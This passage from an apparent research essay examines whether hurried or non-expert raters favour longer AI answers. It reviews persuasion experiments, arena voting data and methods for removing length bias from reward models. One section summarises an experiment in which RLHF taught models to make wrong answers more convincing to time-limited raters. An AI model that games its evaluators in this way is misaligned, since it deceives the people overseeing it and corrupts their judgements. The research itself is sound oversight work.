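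Participants decided for themselves how long to take, which can hide the benefit of extra time. Suppose every minute of checking raises anyone's accuracy by ten percentage points. A knowledgeable person who would score 70% without checking spends one minute on each claim and reaches 80%. A less knowledgeable person starts at 50%, spends three minutes and also reaches 80%. Because their scores are the same, there is no correlation between time and accuracy, even though checking helped both of them. If an employer limited everyone to one minute, the second person would fall to 60%.

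Letting raters choose their own time hides the effect in another way. People tend to stop when they think more reading won't help. If they judge this well, those who stopped after two and a half minutes would gain little from having five, but could do much worse with only one. Google's raters had less time than they would have chosen, and we can learn little from Si and colleagues' figures about the effect of such a limit.

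The correlation between time spent and accuracy can be misleading. In the group that saw only ChatGPT's explanation, slower participants were less accurate, but that is poor evidence that thinking harder makes people worse at judging facts. Anyone who accepted every verdict would have scored about 78%, above the group's average of 74%, so participants who hesitated and sometimes overruled ChatGPT may have lowered their scores by doing so.

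The sample is also small. If each participant counts as one observation, the overall figure is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.12 to 0.31, and the range is far wider within a single group of 16.

Comparing the groups is safer, though it tests the effect of the kind of help, not the amount of time. The explanation and the passages led to nearly the same overall accuracy, 74% and 73%, but people took 1.01 minutes per claim with the explanation and 2.53 with the passages. When ChatGPT was wrong, people with only the explanation were right 35% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others. Participants who had both the passages and the explanation took 2.7 minutes per claim and were right on only 43% of the claims ChatGPT got wrong. They had ample evidence and set their own pace, but a confident wrong explanation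 probably still misled some of them.

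## Why little checking time should make length count for more

In theory, a rater with little time to check should give length more weight. Experiments on persuasion moderately support this. In one, people who knew little about a subject agreed more with a long version of a message than with a short one, while better-informed people did not. But the evidence is old and statistically weak, and it concerns readers' knowledge and motivation more than the time they had.

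### How a careful rater would use length

Suppose a rater wants only to find the better of two answers and weighs each piece of evidence by its reliability. The calculation below uses invented numbers to illustrate what this rater would do.

Statisticians measure reliability by precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error. Before looking at the answers, the rater assumes that neither is better, and this assumption has a precision of 1. The difference in length is a rough measurement of the difference in quality, with precision a. Checking for t minutes gives a second measurement, with precision t/h. Here h is the verification cost, expressed as the minutes of checking needed to gain one unit of precision. The rater's best estimate is a weighted average of the starting assumption and the two measurements, and the weight on length is

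w = a / (1 + a + t/h)

Let a be 0.25, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45 between length and quality. The table gives the weight in four cases. It also shows how often the rater would choose the longer answer, assuming that quality and the errors follow bell curves. In the last column, the two answers are equally good and one is longer by one standard deviation, so any figure above 50% is length bias.

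| Checking time | Verification cost | Weight on length | Longer answer chosen, all pairs | Longer answer chosen, equal quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 3 minutes | 0.04 | 66% | 60% |
| 3 minutes | 3 minutes | 0.11 | 70% | 71% |
| 3 minutes | 30 minutes | 0.19 | 84% | 96% |
| None | Any | 0.20 | 100% | 100% |

With these numbers, the longer answer is better in 65% of pairs, so a rater with plenty of time chooses it about that often. Hurried raters choose it too often, even though they make the best use of the evidence they have.

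The formula depends on time and the difficulty of checking only through their ratio, t/h. Cutting the time to a fifth therefore has the same effect as making the answers five times harder to check, which is why premises 5 and 6 are so closely related. The formula also implies that more time helps most when the rater could check the answer but does not have long enough to do it, so premise 5 should fail for raters who lack the skill. If a rater can hardly read code, h might be 300 minutes, and going from 3 minutes to 15 would lower the weight on length only from 0.198 to 0.192.

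### When developers train for length

Relying on length can be reasonable. In the third case, where checking takes 30 minutes and the rater has 3, the rater finds the better answer 67% of the time. Ignoring length would reduce this to 60%.

This holds only while longer answers tend to be better. A model trained on raters' choices may learn to write at length whether or not it has more to say. If length no longer has any connection with quality but raters keep using it as before, nearly all the loss in accuracy is among raters who can't check much. The rater in the third case is then right only 55% of the time, less often than if they ignored length, while the rater with 15 minutes and easy answers falls only from 87% to 86%.

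The weight on length in the rater's estimate of quality cannot exceed a/(1 + a), or 0.20 here, however little time the rater has. A rater with 3 minutes for a 30-minute check already gives length a weight of 0.19, so answers that are even harder to check would make almost no difference to the estimate.

The limit does not apply to the choice between A and B. If length is the only evidence, even a very small weight on it makes the longer answer win every time. In the table, the weight barely changes between the last two rows, but the share of choices that go to the longer answer rises from 84% to 100%.

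### Ties and doubt

One objection is that a rater who cannot check the answers may declare a tie or report doubt instead of choosing. The calculation partly supports this. If one answer is longer by a standard deviation and there is no time to check either, the careful rater should be only 69% sure that the longer one is better. A rater who calls a tie whenever they are less than 75% sure would do so in 23% of pairs in the first case, 45% in the second, 75% in the third and 82% in the fourth. A shortage of time would then mainly produce more ties, and the rater would choose only when they had better evidence or the answers differed greatly in length.

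The effect of little checking time depends on what the rater may record. The lawyers in the experiment by Yang and colleagues could skip tasks outside their expertise, but they could not record a tie. When developers reduce a scale of preferences to a choice of A or B, they give a preference held with 69% confidence the same label as a near certainty.

Letting raters express doubt would not fully solve the problem, because length can affect how much doubt they feel. When Steyvers and colleagues asked people for probabilities, longer explanations still raised their confidence.

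### The trade-off in persuasion research

*Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) describes a similar trade-off in how people judge persuasive messages. Systematic readers try to understand the arguments and assess whether they support the conclusion, while heuristic readers rely on a simple rule, such as that experts are usually right. The rule saves effort but leads to more mistakes, so Chaiken expected people to read systematically when being right mattered more to them than saving effort.

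In a later chapter on the theory, Chaiken listed a message's length and its number of arguments among the surface features that people may use in this way. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2012) add that people differ in how reliable they think such a rule is in a given situation. That perceived reliability corresponds to a in the formula, so the formula can also describe raters who have learned to distrust long answers.

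The theory also covers people who are willing to read carefully but cannot. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) note that Chaiken's theory and its main rival, the elaboration likelihood model, both predict that when conditions restrict careful thought about the arguments, opinions should change through the less effortful route. A tight time limit is one such condition, so premise 5 is a fair application of both theories. But neither theory implies that people will use length as their cue, since a reader in a hurry could also go by who wrote the message or how friendly it sounds.

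### Readers who know little

In the experiment closest to the formula, Wood, Kallgren and Preisler varied length while trying to keep the content the same (*Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, 1985). They first measured what 120 students knew about preserving the environment by giving them two minutes to list facts about the subject and another two to list relevant things they had done. They then divided the students into three groups by the total number of items each had listed.

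One or two weeks later, each student read an interview in which a biology graduate student gave three arguments against preservation. The strong arguments cited credible sources, for instance on the cost of regulation. The weak ones included the claim that a third world war would leave nobody to enjoy the environment. Each argument had a short version of roughly 70 to 80 words and a long version of about 160. The long versions added words and detail but made essentially the same points, and students in a pretest rated the two versions about equally strong.

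The students then gave their opinion on a 15-point scale. In the table, a higher score means a student moved further towards the interviewee's position. The figures average the results for strong and weak arguments.

| Knowledge of the subject | Students | Long message | Short message | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 39 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| Medium | 41 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 0.2 |
| High | 40 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 0.1 |

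The long message persuaded the least knowledgeable students more than the short one did (p < 0.05), but strong arguments did not persuade them more than weak ones. The most knowledgeable students responded to the strength of the arguments and not to the length of the message. The formula implies this pattern if knowledge makes verification easier.

Students in general rated the interviewee as more expert when his message was long, even if its length did not affect their opinions. Wood and colleagues suggest that people can notice a cue and examine the arguments at the same time. The better-informed students probably noticed the length too, but had better evidence to weigh against it.

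The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The effect of length did not differ significantly between the knowledge groups (p < 0.17), and a narrower test for a steady trend across the groups came only somewhat closer to significance (p < 0.10). Each combination of knowledge, strength and length had between 8 and 14 students. It is therefore fairly likely that length affected the least knowledgeable students, but much less certain that it affected them more than the others.

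The researchers also did not assign knowledge at random. People who could list more facts tended to care more about the subject, so some of the difference could come from motivation rather than knowledge. Knowledge of another topic, psychological research, did not predict the students' response to the message, so general intelligence or diligence is a less likely explanation.

These students read one message and reported their own opinions, whereas a rater compares two answers and may be trying to judge them by somebody else's standards. But the experiment has one advantage over a forced choice, because students who were unsure could have kept their original opinion, yet the least knowledgeable ones moved towards the position of the long message.

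### Readers who have little reason to care

Chaiken's first experiment varied motivation, and its result supported the argument from length less well. She told students at the University of Massachusetts that they would later be interviewed about a topic and discuss it in a group. Each then read an interview with a university administrator who argued either that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night or that the university should switch to three terms. Some students read about the topic they expected to discuss, which gave them a reason to get it right, while the others read about a different topic.

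The administrator first either praised or insulted undergraduates, then gave either two arguments or six. The table shows how many points the message moved the 183 students whose data Chaiken analysed, on a 15-point scale. The figures for the number of arguments are averaged over the likable and unlikable versions, and the figures for likability are averaged over the two-argument and six-argument versions.

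| Topic of the message | Six arguments | Two arguments | Likable speaker | Unlikable speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one the student would discuss | 3.0 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| A different one | 2.3 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 1.2 |

Six arguments persuaded the motivated students significantly more than two did. The experimenter secretly timed the reading, and these students spent longer on it than the less motivated students and remembered more of the arguments. The less motivated students were swayed by whether they liked the speaker, and the number of arguments had no significant effect on them. If length were the cue that careless readers use, it should have mattered more to them than to the motivated students.

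The result makes sense given what the extra length contained. Six arguments give a reader who follows them more reasons to be convinced than two do. In Wood and colleagues' experiment, however, the long version made the same three points in more words. Chaiken's motivated students may therefore have responded to length because it added information, while the unmotivated ones used a cue that took even less effort than counting arguments.

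A second experiment, with 80 students in Toronto, put the two cues in conflict. Students read either five arguments from an unlikable speaker or one argument from a likable speaker. Those led to think the change to three terms was years away shifted their opinions by 4.7 points after the single argument and 2.2 after the five. Students who thought the change was close shifted slightly more after the five arguments, but that difference was not significant. A hurried rater might likewise prefer a short, friendly answer to a long, unfriendly one.

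Chaiken's evidence has the same statistical weakness as that of Wood and colleagues. In her first experiment, the number of arguments had a significant effect on the more motivated students but not on the less motivated ones, yet the difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.24). The less motivated students also changed their opinions somewhat more after six arguments than after two.

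### More arguments, good and bad

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo (1984) ran an experiment that can separate the two explanations. Undergraduates read an editorial that gave either three or nine arguments for a campus policy, all strong or all weak. Petty and Cacioppo also varied involvement, meaning how much the issue mattered to the reader. *15 reasons you should read this article!* (Catapano, 2023) summarises the experiment.

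When involvement was low, nine arguments persuaded the students more than three, whether the arguments were strong or weak. When involvement was high, nine strong arguments persuaded them more than three, but nine weak arguments persuaded them less. The weak arguments are the important test because adding more of them should make readers less convinced if they assess the arguments, as happened with the highly involved students, and more convinced if they only notice how many there are, as happened with the others.

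These results support both premise 4 and premise 5. People used quantity as a cue when they had little reason to make an effort, and similar people rejected it when they had more reason to. The results for involved readers agree with Chaiken's if her arguments were reasonably strong. The results for uninvolved readers do not, perhaps because Chaiken also gave her readers a speaker to like or dislike.

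*How Argument Numerosity Shapes Firm-Generated Content Effectiveness* (Pozharliev, 2025) describes the same two possibilities for advertising. Extra arguments may persuade because they give people more information to consider, or because people follow the rule, in Petty and Cacioppo's words, "the more arguments, the better". An experiment that Catapano describes probably shows the first. Participants imagined that they were jurors and read one, four or seven arguments from each side. They thought the defendant guiltier when the prosecution gave more arguments, and less guilty when the defence did. A juror who weighs the evidence carefully could respond this way.

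### Attempts to repeat the results

At least one experiment similar to Petty and Cacioppo's found no significant effect of the number of arguments, either alone or in combination with involvement. The experiment, reported in *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, again compared nine arguments with three. The researchers let some students vote on the questions in their own final examination so that they would be highly involved. The researchers suggest that mentioning the examination may have made everyone more diligent. The arguments were also of moderate quality, and the earlier findings suggest that adding moderate arguments might not move involved readers much in either direction. But that would not explain why the number of arguments didn't sway uninvolved readers either.

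Research on the broader theory has also had mixed results. *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a dissertation, describes earlier findings on readers with a personal stake in an issue as "somewhat unstable". Many Labs 3, a much larger test, repeated a related 1983 experiment on people who enjoy thinking. Under the theory, these people should respond more to the strength of arguments. *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, reports that strong arguments seemed more compelling than weak ones to the 2,365 participants, but that people who enjoyed thinking did not respond reliably more to the difference.

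Luttrell, Petty and Xu later revised the procedure in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* (2017). They found evidence consistent with the original finding using the revised version, but again not using the Many Labs version. The effect may therefore be real but sensitive to how researchers set up the experiment. None of these studies tested length directly. Still, they suggest caution about applying results from small groups of students in the 1980s to paid raters, whose task and incentives are quite different.

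### When length makes readers suspicious

Length can also count against a writer. Catapano, with Mohamed Hussein and Zakary Tormala, showed people an Instagram post that recommended a brand of coffee for either three reasons or nine. With nine reasons, people thought the author knew more about the coffee but was also more biased. The two impressions largely cancelled out. People liked the brand slightly more after nine reasons, but were no more interested in trying it.

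In a second experiment, participants read one or ten positive reviews of a restaurant, all by the same reviewer. Ten reviews again made the reviewer seem both more expert and more biased, and had no overall effect on opinions of the restaurant. In a third experiment, with 969 people in the final analysis, the number of reviews ranged from one to ten, and both impressions were already stronger at two reviews than at one. Most participants expected a reviewer to post only once, which may explain why suspicion began at two reviews. *Fifteen Reasons You Should Read This Paper* (2025), apparently the published account of these experiments, presents them in its abstract as a challenge to the general belief that more is better in persuasion.

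Raters may have less reason to suspect a chatbot of wanting to sell them something. But they could learn from experience that a model pads its answers, and then use a lower value of a. This would limit how long a developer could gain from padding, provided raters find out that the long answers were no better. Raters who have three minutes for a 30-minute check most need to correct their habits, but they will rarely find this out.

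### Varying the time

None of these experiments gave some readers less time than others. Motivated readers in Chaiken's experiment chose to take longer, so their extra time was a result of the treatment. This is an important gap for premise 5, because an employer who doubles the time limit does not necessarily make raters care more or know more.

Teachers who mark essays also have to judge long texts quickly. Yang and colleagues cite a study of teachers and essay length (Fleckenstein et al., 2020) to support the claim that length can bias human preferences. They also warn that raters may agree because they rely on the same surface features, in which case adding more raters would not remove the bias.

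Yang and colleagues did not control how long their lawyers spent on each evaluation, which makes it difficult to learn about the effect of time from their study. The instructions encouraged the lawyers to spend no more than 20 minutes on an evaluation. The median was 1.92 minutes for a comparison and 4.73 for scoring one document with a checklist. Each lawyer compared the same three documents in three pairs, so a lawyer working at the median pace spent less than six minutes on all three. That is enough time to read about 1,400 words at an ordinary speed, while two documents could differ in length by a thousand words. Yang and colleagues suggest that the lawyers may have been quick partly because they relied on shortcuts such as favouring the longer document.

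If so, these lawyers finished early because they picked the longer document, whereas premise 5 requires that a lack of time causes people to rely on length. Most comparisons took far less than the 20-minute limit, so the limit cannot have forced many lawyers to hurry, although they may have had other work waiting. Lawyers who took longer may also have had harder pairs or been less confident, as with the slower participants in Si and colleagues' experiment.

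A direct test would randomly assign raters a limit of either 3 or 15 minutes per pair. Both groups would judge the same pairs and get the same hourly pay, so that working fast would not earn more. With ordinary pairs, the invented numbers above imply that raters would choose the longer answer 70% of the time under the short limit and 66% under the long one. An experiment would need about 1,900 independent judgements at each limit to have an 80% chance of detecting so small a difference. With pairs of equal quality, the expected rates are 71% and 60%, so about 270 judgements at each limit would be enough.

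The raters would also need to be able to check the answers in 15 minutes. If such raters used the time to check and still preferred the longer of two equally good answers just as often, they would probably be choosing it because they like length, and premise 5 would be wrong about them.

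## Whether cheap cues count for more when answers are harder to check

According to premise 6, raters will rely more on cheap cues as AI outputs get harder to check. The available comparisons mostly support this, but none tests it properly. Researchers who vote on scientific answers give less credit for length and irrelevant citations than the general public does, and people who ask for a simple fact give less credit for length than people who want an analysis. Each difference has at least one other plausible explanation. The most relevant experiment shows that training can make wrong answers more convincing to raters who lack time to check them, which is a serious problem but somewhat different from the one in premise 6.

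### Researchers and the general public

How hard an answer is to check depends on who is checking it. A chemist may see at once that a claim about a reaction is false, while most people would have to look it up. If raters rely more on length when an answer is harder to check, length should matter less to raters who know the subject.

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a voting site for questions about the scientific literature that works much like Chatbot Arena. A user might ask about the current challenges in characterising large RNA molecules. The site finds 30 relevant passages from papers, gives them to two models, and shows the user both answers with their citations. The first voters were 102 researchers, mostly graduate students, who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and had an hour's training. The site collected more than 20,000 votes in its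 first eight months.

Zhao and colleagues estimated how much length affected these votes, using the same kind of regression as LMSYS. They compared the weight on length with those from three other voting sites. The last column of the table converts each weight into the longer answer's chance of winning when two equally strong models' answers differ in length by one unit.

| Site | Subject of the questions | Weight on length | Longer answer wins |
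|---|---|---|---|
| SciArena | Scientific literature | 0.141 | 54% |
| Chatbot Arena | Anything | 0.25 | 56% |
| Vision Arena | Images | 0.27 | 57% |
| Search Arena | Anything, with web search | 0.33 | 58% |

SciArena's weight is a little over half of Chatbot Arena's and less than half of Search Arena's. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that SciArena's voters are less biased towards length, which is what one would expect of experts if premise 6 is true.

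The order of the other three sites fits less well. Answers on Search Arena link to their sources, which should make many claims easier to check than on Chatbot Arena, yet length counts for more on Search Arena. Perhaps few voters click the links, or perhaps a longer answer from a model that searches the web contains more of what they wanted to know.

The sites also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of expertise. SciArena removes bold text, headings and bullet points from answers before voting, so a preference for formatting cannot be mistaken for a preference for length there. The two models on SciArena also work from the same 30 passages, so the longer answer is less likely to contain something the other model never found. Even voters who cared only about content would therefore favor longer answers less there.

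The units may not match either. If each site divides length differences by its own standard deviation, one unit can mean a larger difference on one site than on the other. If length differences on SciArena were spread only 56% as widely as on Chatbot Arena, voters with the same taste for length would produce weights of about 0.14 on SciArena and 0.25 on Chatbot Arena. The spread on SciArena could well be narrower, since its models all answer from the same material under the same instructions.

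Expert evaluators can still rely on cheap cues. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' experiment had the skill to check the documents, but they probably did little checking, and their preferences depended heavily on length.

### Irrelevant citations

Citations allow a better comparison between the two groups of voters. Voters can easily see how many citations an answer has, but they can't tell a supporting citation from an irrelevant one unless they open the source or remember what it contains. A voter who counts citations without checking them will therefore probably reward both kinds.

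In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed about 12,000 votes on answers from models that search the web. Users mostly asked for more than a single fact. For about 800 conversations, the researchers had a language model break the answers into claims and judge whether each cited page supported, contradicted or was irrelevant to its claim. They added the number of citations of each kind to the regression. Zhao and colleagues did much the same with 3,000 votes from SciArena, but counted irrelevant and contradicting citations together.

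| Weight on | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| All citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (with contradicting ones) |
| Contradicting citations | Not significant | Counted with irrelevant ones |

On Search Arena, an irrelevant citation helped an answer almost as much as a supporting one. Some of these citations linked to pages on loosely related subjects, and others accompanied claims that went slightly beyond what the page said. A voter would have had to read the page to notice. On SciArena, citations that didn't support the text hurt an answer about as much as good ones helped it.

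This is the best evidence for premise 6 from comparing raters, because a difference in units cannot explain it. Changing the unit can affect a weight's size but not its sign.

The combined weight could still be negative if the researchers on SciArena strongly disliked contradicting citations but did not mind irrelevant ones. The votes also don't show whether anybody opened a source. A model that misreads papers probably makes other mistakes too, and a voter who knew the field could have rejected its answer for those. That would still fit the premise, since knowing the field makes an answer easier to check. It is harder to rule out that the SciArena voters took more care because they had training and were asking about research. Miroyan and colleagues stress that their own analysis shows correlations, not causes.

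### Length when content is held constant

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, August 2026) casts doubt on the first comparison. It reanalyzes 12,249 votes from SciArena and 169 from ResearchQA, a smaller collection in which PhD-level annotators compared answers to scientific questions. The human judges in both collections had access to the cited sources.

The regression includes a measure of unique content, which is how much of one answer the other does not cover. A program estimates this by comparing the meanings of the words in the two answers. The regression also includes the variety of sources, which is higher when an answer draws evenly on many papers than when it relies mostly on a few. The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes when a feature increases by one standard deviation relative to the other answer.

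| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |
| Unique content | +4.2 | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| Variety of sources | +1.8 | +11.7 |

On SciArena, length no longer had a reliable effect once the regression included a term for content. The 95% confidence interval runs from −3.4 to +1.0 points, whereas the weight of 0.141 that Zhao and colleagues found corresponds to about +3.5. This drop would be expected if the researchers who voted preferred answers that said more, and the simpler regression attributed that preference to length. The two analyses also differ in which votes they include and how they measure length, which may explain part of the drop.

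If content explains most of the 0.141, the weights for the other sites may also shrink once an analyst controls for content. The gap between SciArena and Chatbot Arena would then be weak evidence of which voters are more biased.

Some length preferences remain after the statistical controls. Hou and colleagues had four automated judges compare the same SciArena answers and applied the same controls. For three of them, a longer answer's chance of winning was still 9 to 11 points higher. Telling the judges to ignore length changed at most about 3% of their decisions. Unlike the human voters, these three judges could not look up the sources, so their result fits premise 6. But the fourth judge, Skywork, could not look them up either and showed no preference for length, perhaps because its developers had trained it specifically to evaluate answers.

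ResearchQA gives the opposite result for people. Its annotators were highly educated, yet longer answers were much more likely to win, with a confidence interval from 14 to 29 points. This is weak evidence against the idea that expertise protects raters from a length preference. All 169 pairs compare the same two models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the regression doesn't control for which model wrote each answer, so the estimated effect of length may include one model's other strengths. Hou and colleagues think that differences in the annotators, the procedure and the answers probably explain why the two collections give different results.

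In both collections, people tended to prefer answers with fewer citations when the variety of papers cited was the same. For example, they would tend to prefer an answer that cites eight papers once each over one that cites the same eight papers twice each. They may therefore have disliked repetition rather than evidence, so the result is compatible with the small positive weight on citations that Zhao and colleagues found without controlling for variety.

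The ResearchQA annotators also marked answers down when the citations in the text did not match the reference list, by about 10 points per standard deviation. Anyone can spot this fault by scrolling to the end of the answer, so the penalty shows that raters make quick checks but is not evidence that they make slower ones. The mismatch had no significant effect on the automated judges.

Hou and colleagues then deliberately damaged reference lists to test automated judges. Shuffling the words in the titles or changing the years lowered a judge's preference for the answer by 6 to 20 points. Swapping the web addresses, so that each title had the wrong link, lowered it by only 2 to 4 points. The judges could not follow the links, which would have exposed the swap. This supports the idea that faults lower a judge's preference less when they are harder to check. But ease of checking cannot be the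 only influence, because wrong years in the past lowered the preference more than years in the future did, even though future years are obviously impossible.

### Easy and hard questions

Comparing questions within one site avoids some of the problems of comparing different sites. Miroyan and colleagues had a language model sort the questions on Search Arena by what the user wanted, such as a fact, an analysis, a recommendation or practical guidance, and then estimated the weight on length for each category. The weight was positive and statistically significant in every category, but it was smallest for requests for a fact, at 0.156, compared with 0.334 for all questions together.

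The difference of 0.18 is unlikely to be due to chance. Requests for a fact made up about 19% of the questions, which suggests roughly 2,400 votes. By a simple calculation, a weight based on that many votes has a standard error of about 0.04, less than a quarter of the difference.

This is also what we would expect from premise 6. A user who asks for a name or a date can often confirm it by opening one link, but checking whether an answer on the pros and cons of nuclear energy is balanced and complete would take hours.

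However, people who ask for a date also want a shorter answer. Replies to factual questions on the site averaged 168 words, against 393 for analyses. In a comparison of models with and without web search, 83% of the searching models' replies to factual questions gave extensive background before the answer. Extra background makes a reply worse for someone who wants a single fact. Miroyan and colleagues interpret the low weight on length as a preference for less wordy answers to such questions, but the votes are not enough to tell whether they are right.

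The results for citations are ambiguous in the same way. The number of citations had its largest effect on requests for analysis and no significant effect on requests for guidance, such as how to install a program. This may be because installation instructions are easy to test by following them, or because someone whose program runs has little use for a source.

A better experiment would keep the questions and answers the same and change only how hard the answers are to check, for instance by giving half of the raters a reliable solution to compare them with. If premise 6 is right, the raters without the solution should choose the longer of two equally good answers more often. Both groups would want the same amount of detail, so that preference could not explain the difference.

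An older study looked for a link between difficulty and shortcuts and found none. In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) paid 73 crowdworkers to write difficult multiple-choice questions about short Wikipedia passages. They recorded the time and keystrokes for each question and looked for signs of low effort, such as copying the passage's wording or taking the correct answer from its first or last sentence. Several of these signs were related to the workers' scores on a test of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, so the signs probably reflect a habit of quick thinking.

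Malaviya and colleagues assumed that a passage was harder if it was longer or named fewer people, places and other specific things. Neither measure correlated significantly with workers' use of shortcuts (correlations ranged from −0.09 to 0.16). Workers also took about as many shortcuts in their later questions as in their first ones, so fatigue seems to have had little effect.

This is weak evidence against premise 6. The workers wrote questions and did not judge answers, so they had nothing to verify. The passages also differed little in difficulty, since even the longest had only 250 words, about a minute's reading. One of the researchers tried to answer the workers' questions after seeing each passage for 30 seconds and got 80% right. We can learn little from such a narrow range of difficulty about the difference between checking a date and checking a legal brief. The study does suggest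 that the habits of individual raters can matter more than moderate differences between tasks.

### Wrong answers that raters could not check in time

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied whether training would make a model's answers more correct or only make them look more correct when raters had too little time to check difficult work thoroughly.

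Half of the experiment used questions about long passages. Each question had two possible answers, and the model chose one and argued for it. Raters could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which would take more than 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed. In three minutes, a rater could read about a fifth of a passage or search it for the relevant part.

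The other half used programming problems. The model wrote a program, and raters had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run the program on inputs they chose. To check whether the programs were correct, Wen and colleagues ran each one on a much larger set of tests, 34 per problem on average. For the reading questions, they used the verdicts of three to five people who worked without a time limit.

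The raters were better qualified and better motivated than many who do this work for a living. The 35 who judged the reading questions were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students. The ten who judged programs were students with experience in the programming language. The researchers dismissed others during a trial phase for carelessness or for agreeing with whatever the model argued. Raters earned $3 for a correct judgement about a reading question and $1.50 for a wrong one. For programs, they earned between $1 for a confident mistake and $9 for a confident correct judgement.

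Wen and colleagues trained models of 7 billion parameters with three rewards. For the reading questions, one reward model learned from judgements that people had made, without a time limit, of similar answers and arguments, and another learned from votes on Chatbot Arena. For programming there were too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This imitated the raters, who in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests. Raters then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which.

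| | Reading, reward from untimed judgements | Reading, reward from Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Raters' error rate before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Raters' error rate after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| False positive rate before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| False positive rate after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

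Approval, the share of outputs that raters judged correct, rose in all three cases, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct than before. After the model was trained with the reward from untimed judgements, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random. The false positive rates come only from problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they compare wrong outputs for the same problems. After training, the wrong outputs looked better supported and showed fewer obvious faults, so the change involved much more than length.

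Raters spent at least as much time on outputs from after training as on those from before it, so laziness does not explain the result. On the reading questions, they used the full three minutes for both. On the programs, they spent slightly longer on the later outputs (558 seconds against 540) and tested them slightly more. The error rate rose for more than 70% of the raters in each reading comparison and for 90% of them in programming, so a few gullible people did not cause the result either.

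Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct. These models got more answers right, and the false positive rate rose much less. The misleading outputs therefore came from rewards that wrong answers could also receive, not from reinforcement learning by itself.

The scoring may exaggerate the effect. Raters stated how confident they were that an output was correct, and only confidence above 50% counted as approval. A rater who moved from "unsure" to "probably correct" on a wrong program therefore added to the false positives. In programming, most of the change was towards 75% confidence rather than certainty. On the reading questions, however, raters more often approved wrong answers with full confidence.

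The experiment supports premise 6 less directly than it may seem. The time limit was always three minutes for reading questions and ten for programs, so we can't tell whether the same raters would have done better with an hour. Wen and colleagues also did not compare easy problems with hard ones. The false positive rate was lower for programs than for reading questions. This may be because running a program is a good check, but the two tasks also had different raters, time limits and kinds of problem.

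Raters' false positive rate can rise even if they rely on easily noticed cues no more than before, because training can make those cues a worse guide. A higher rate therefore doesn't by itself show that raters rely more on such cues when answers are harder to check.

The experiment shows that how hard an answer is to check doesn't depend only on the task. The problems, raters and time limits stayed the same, and the raters tried at least as hard, but they made more mistakes after the model was trained. A forecast that considers only how difficult future tasks will be could be too optimistic, because training can also make answers to today's tasks harder to check. The size of the effect may be different now, since the models were small and are long out of date.

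The result also complicates the link between premise 6 and time pressure. The false positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points after training with the reward model that had learned from untimed judgements, and by 23.5 points with the one that had learned from Arena votes. The misled raters had little time, but the people whose judgements trained the first reward model had no time limit. Giving more time to the raters who supply the training data may therefore not prevent a model from learning to produce convincing mistakes.

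## What happens when training stops rewarding length

Developers can often shorten a model's answers with little loss in measured quality, but the model may still exploit superficial cues. In one 2026 experiment, a model trained with a very mild correction for length scored as well as a model that wrote twice as much. In another, a heavier penalty made the model less accurate and slightly more confident.

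Remedies for length bias also test whether length is just the most easily measured of several superficial cues that reward models respond to. If it is, a language model that can no longer gain by writing more should rely more on the other cues. If length bias is an isolated fault, removing it should improve the model's responses without that side effect.

### How the remedies work

The simplest remedy is a length penalty. Developers choose its strength by trial and error, since a weak penalty leaves the bias in place and a strong one rewards curt answers. In experiments by Singhal and colleagues, a penalty kept the reward from rising at all on two of three datasets.

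In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) changed the reward model instead. They gave it two final layers, or heads, one to score an answer's quality and one to score its length. They trained the sum of the two scores to predict the raters' choices. A second training objective makes the length score track the number of tokens and keeps the quality score uncorrelated with it. After training the reward model, developers discard the length score and train the language model on the quality score alone.

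On a test set where raters preferred the longer answer 66% of the time, the rank correlation between reward and length (Kendall's tau) fell from 0.42 for an ordinary reward model to 0.01 for the quality score. Accuracy hardly changed, falling from 70.1% to 69.2%. But the quality score still agreed with raters far more often when they chose the longer answer (82.4%) than when they chose the shorter one (45.4%). These figures imply that it ranked the longer answer first in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model. A reward model equally accurate on both kinds of pair would have done so in about 56%.

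A correlation of zero and a 73% preference for the longer answer can both be true, because Chen and colleagues removed the correlation across batches of answers to different questions, while each pair compares two answers to the same question. The method still seems to have helped. At all three average lengths tested, eight college students preferred answers from models trained with this reward model to answers of the same average length from models trained with a length penalty. Attempts by others to reproduce the benefit have been less successful. In one, training with the two-headed reward model produced answers about a fifth shorter than ordinary training did, but no better, winning 28% of comparisons and losing 31%.

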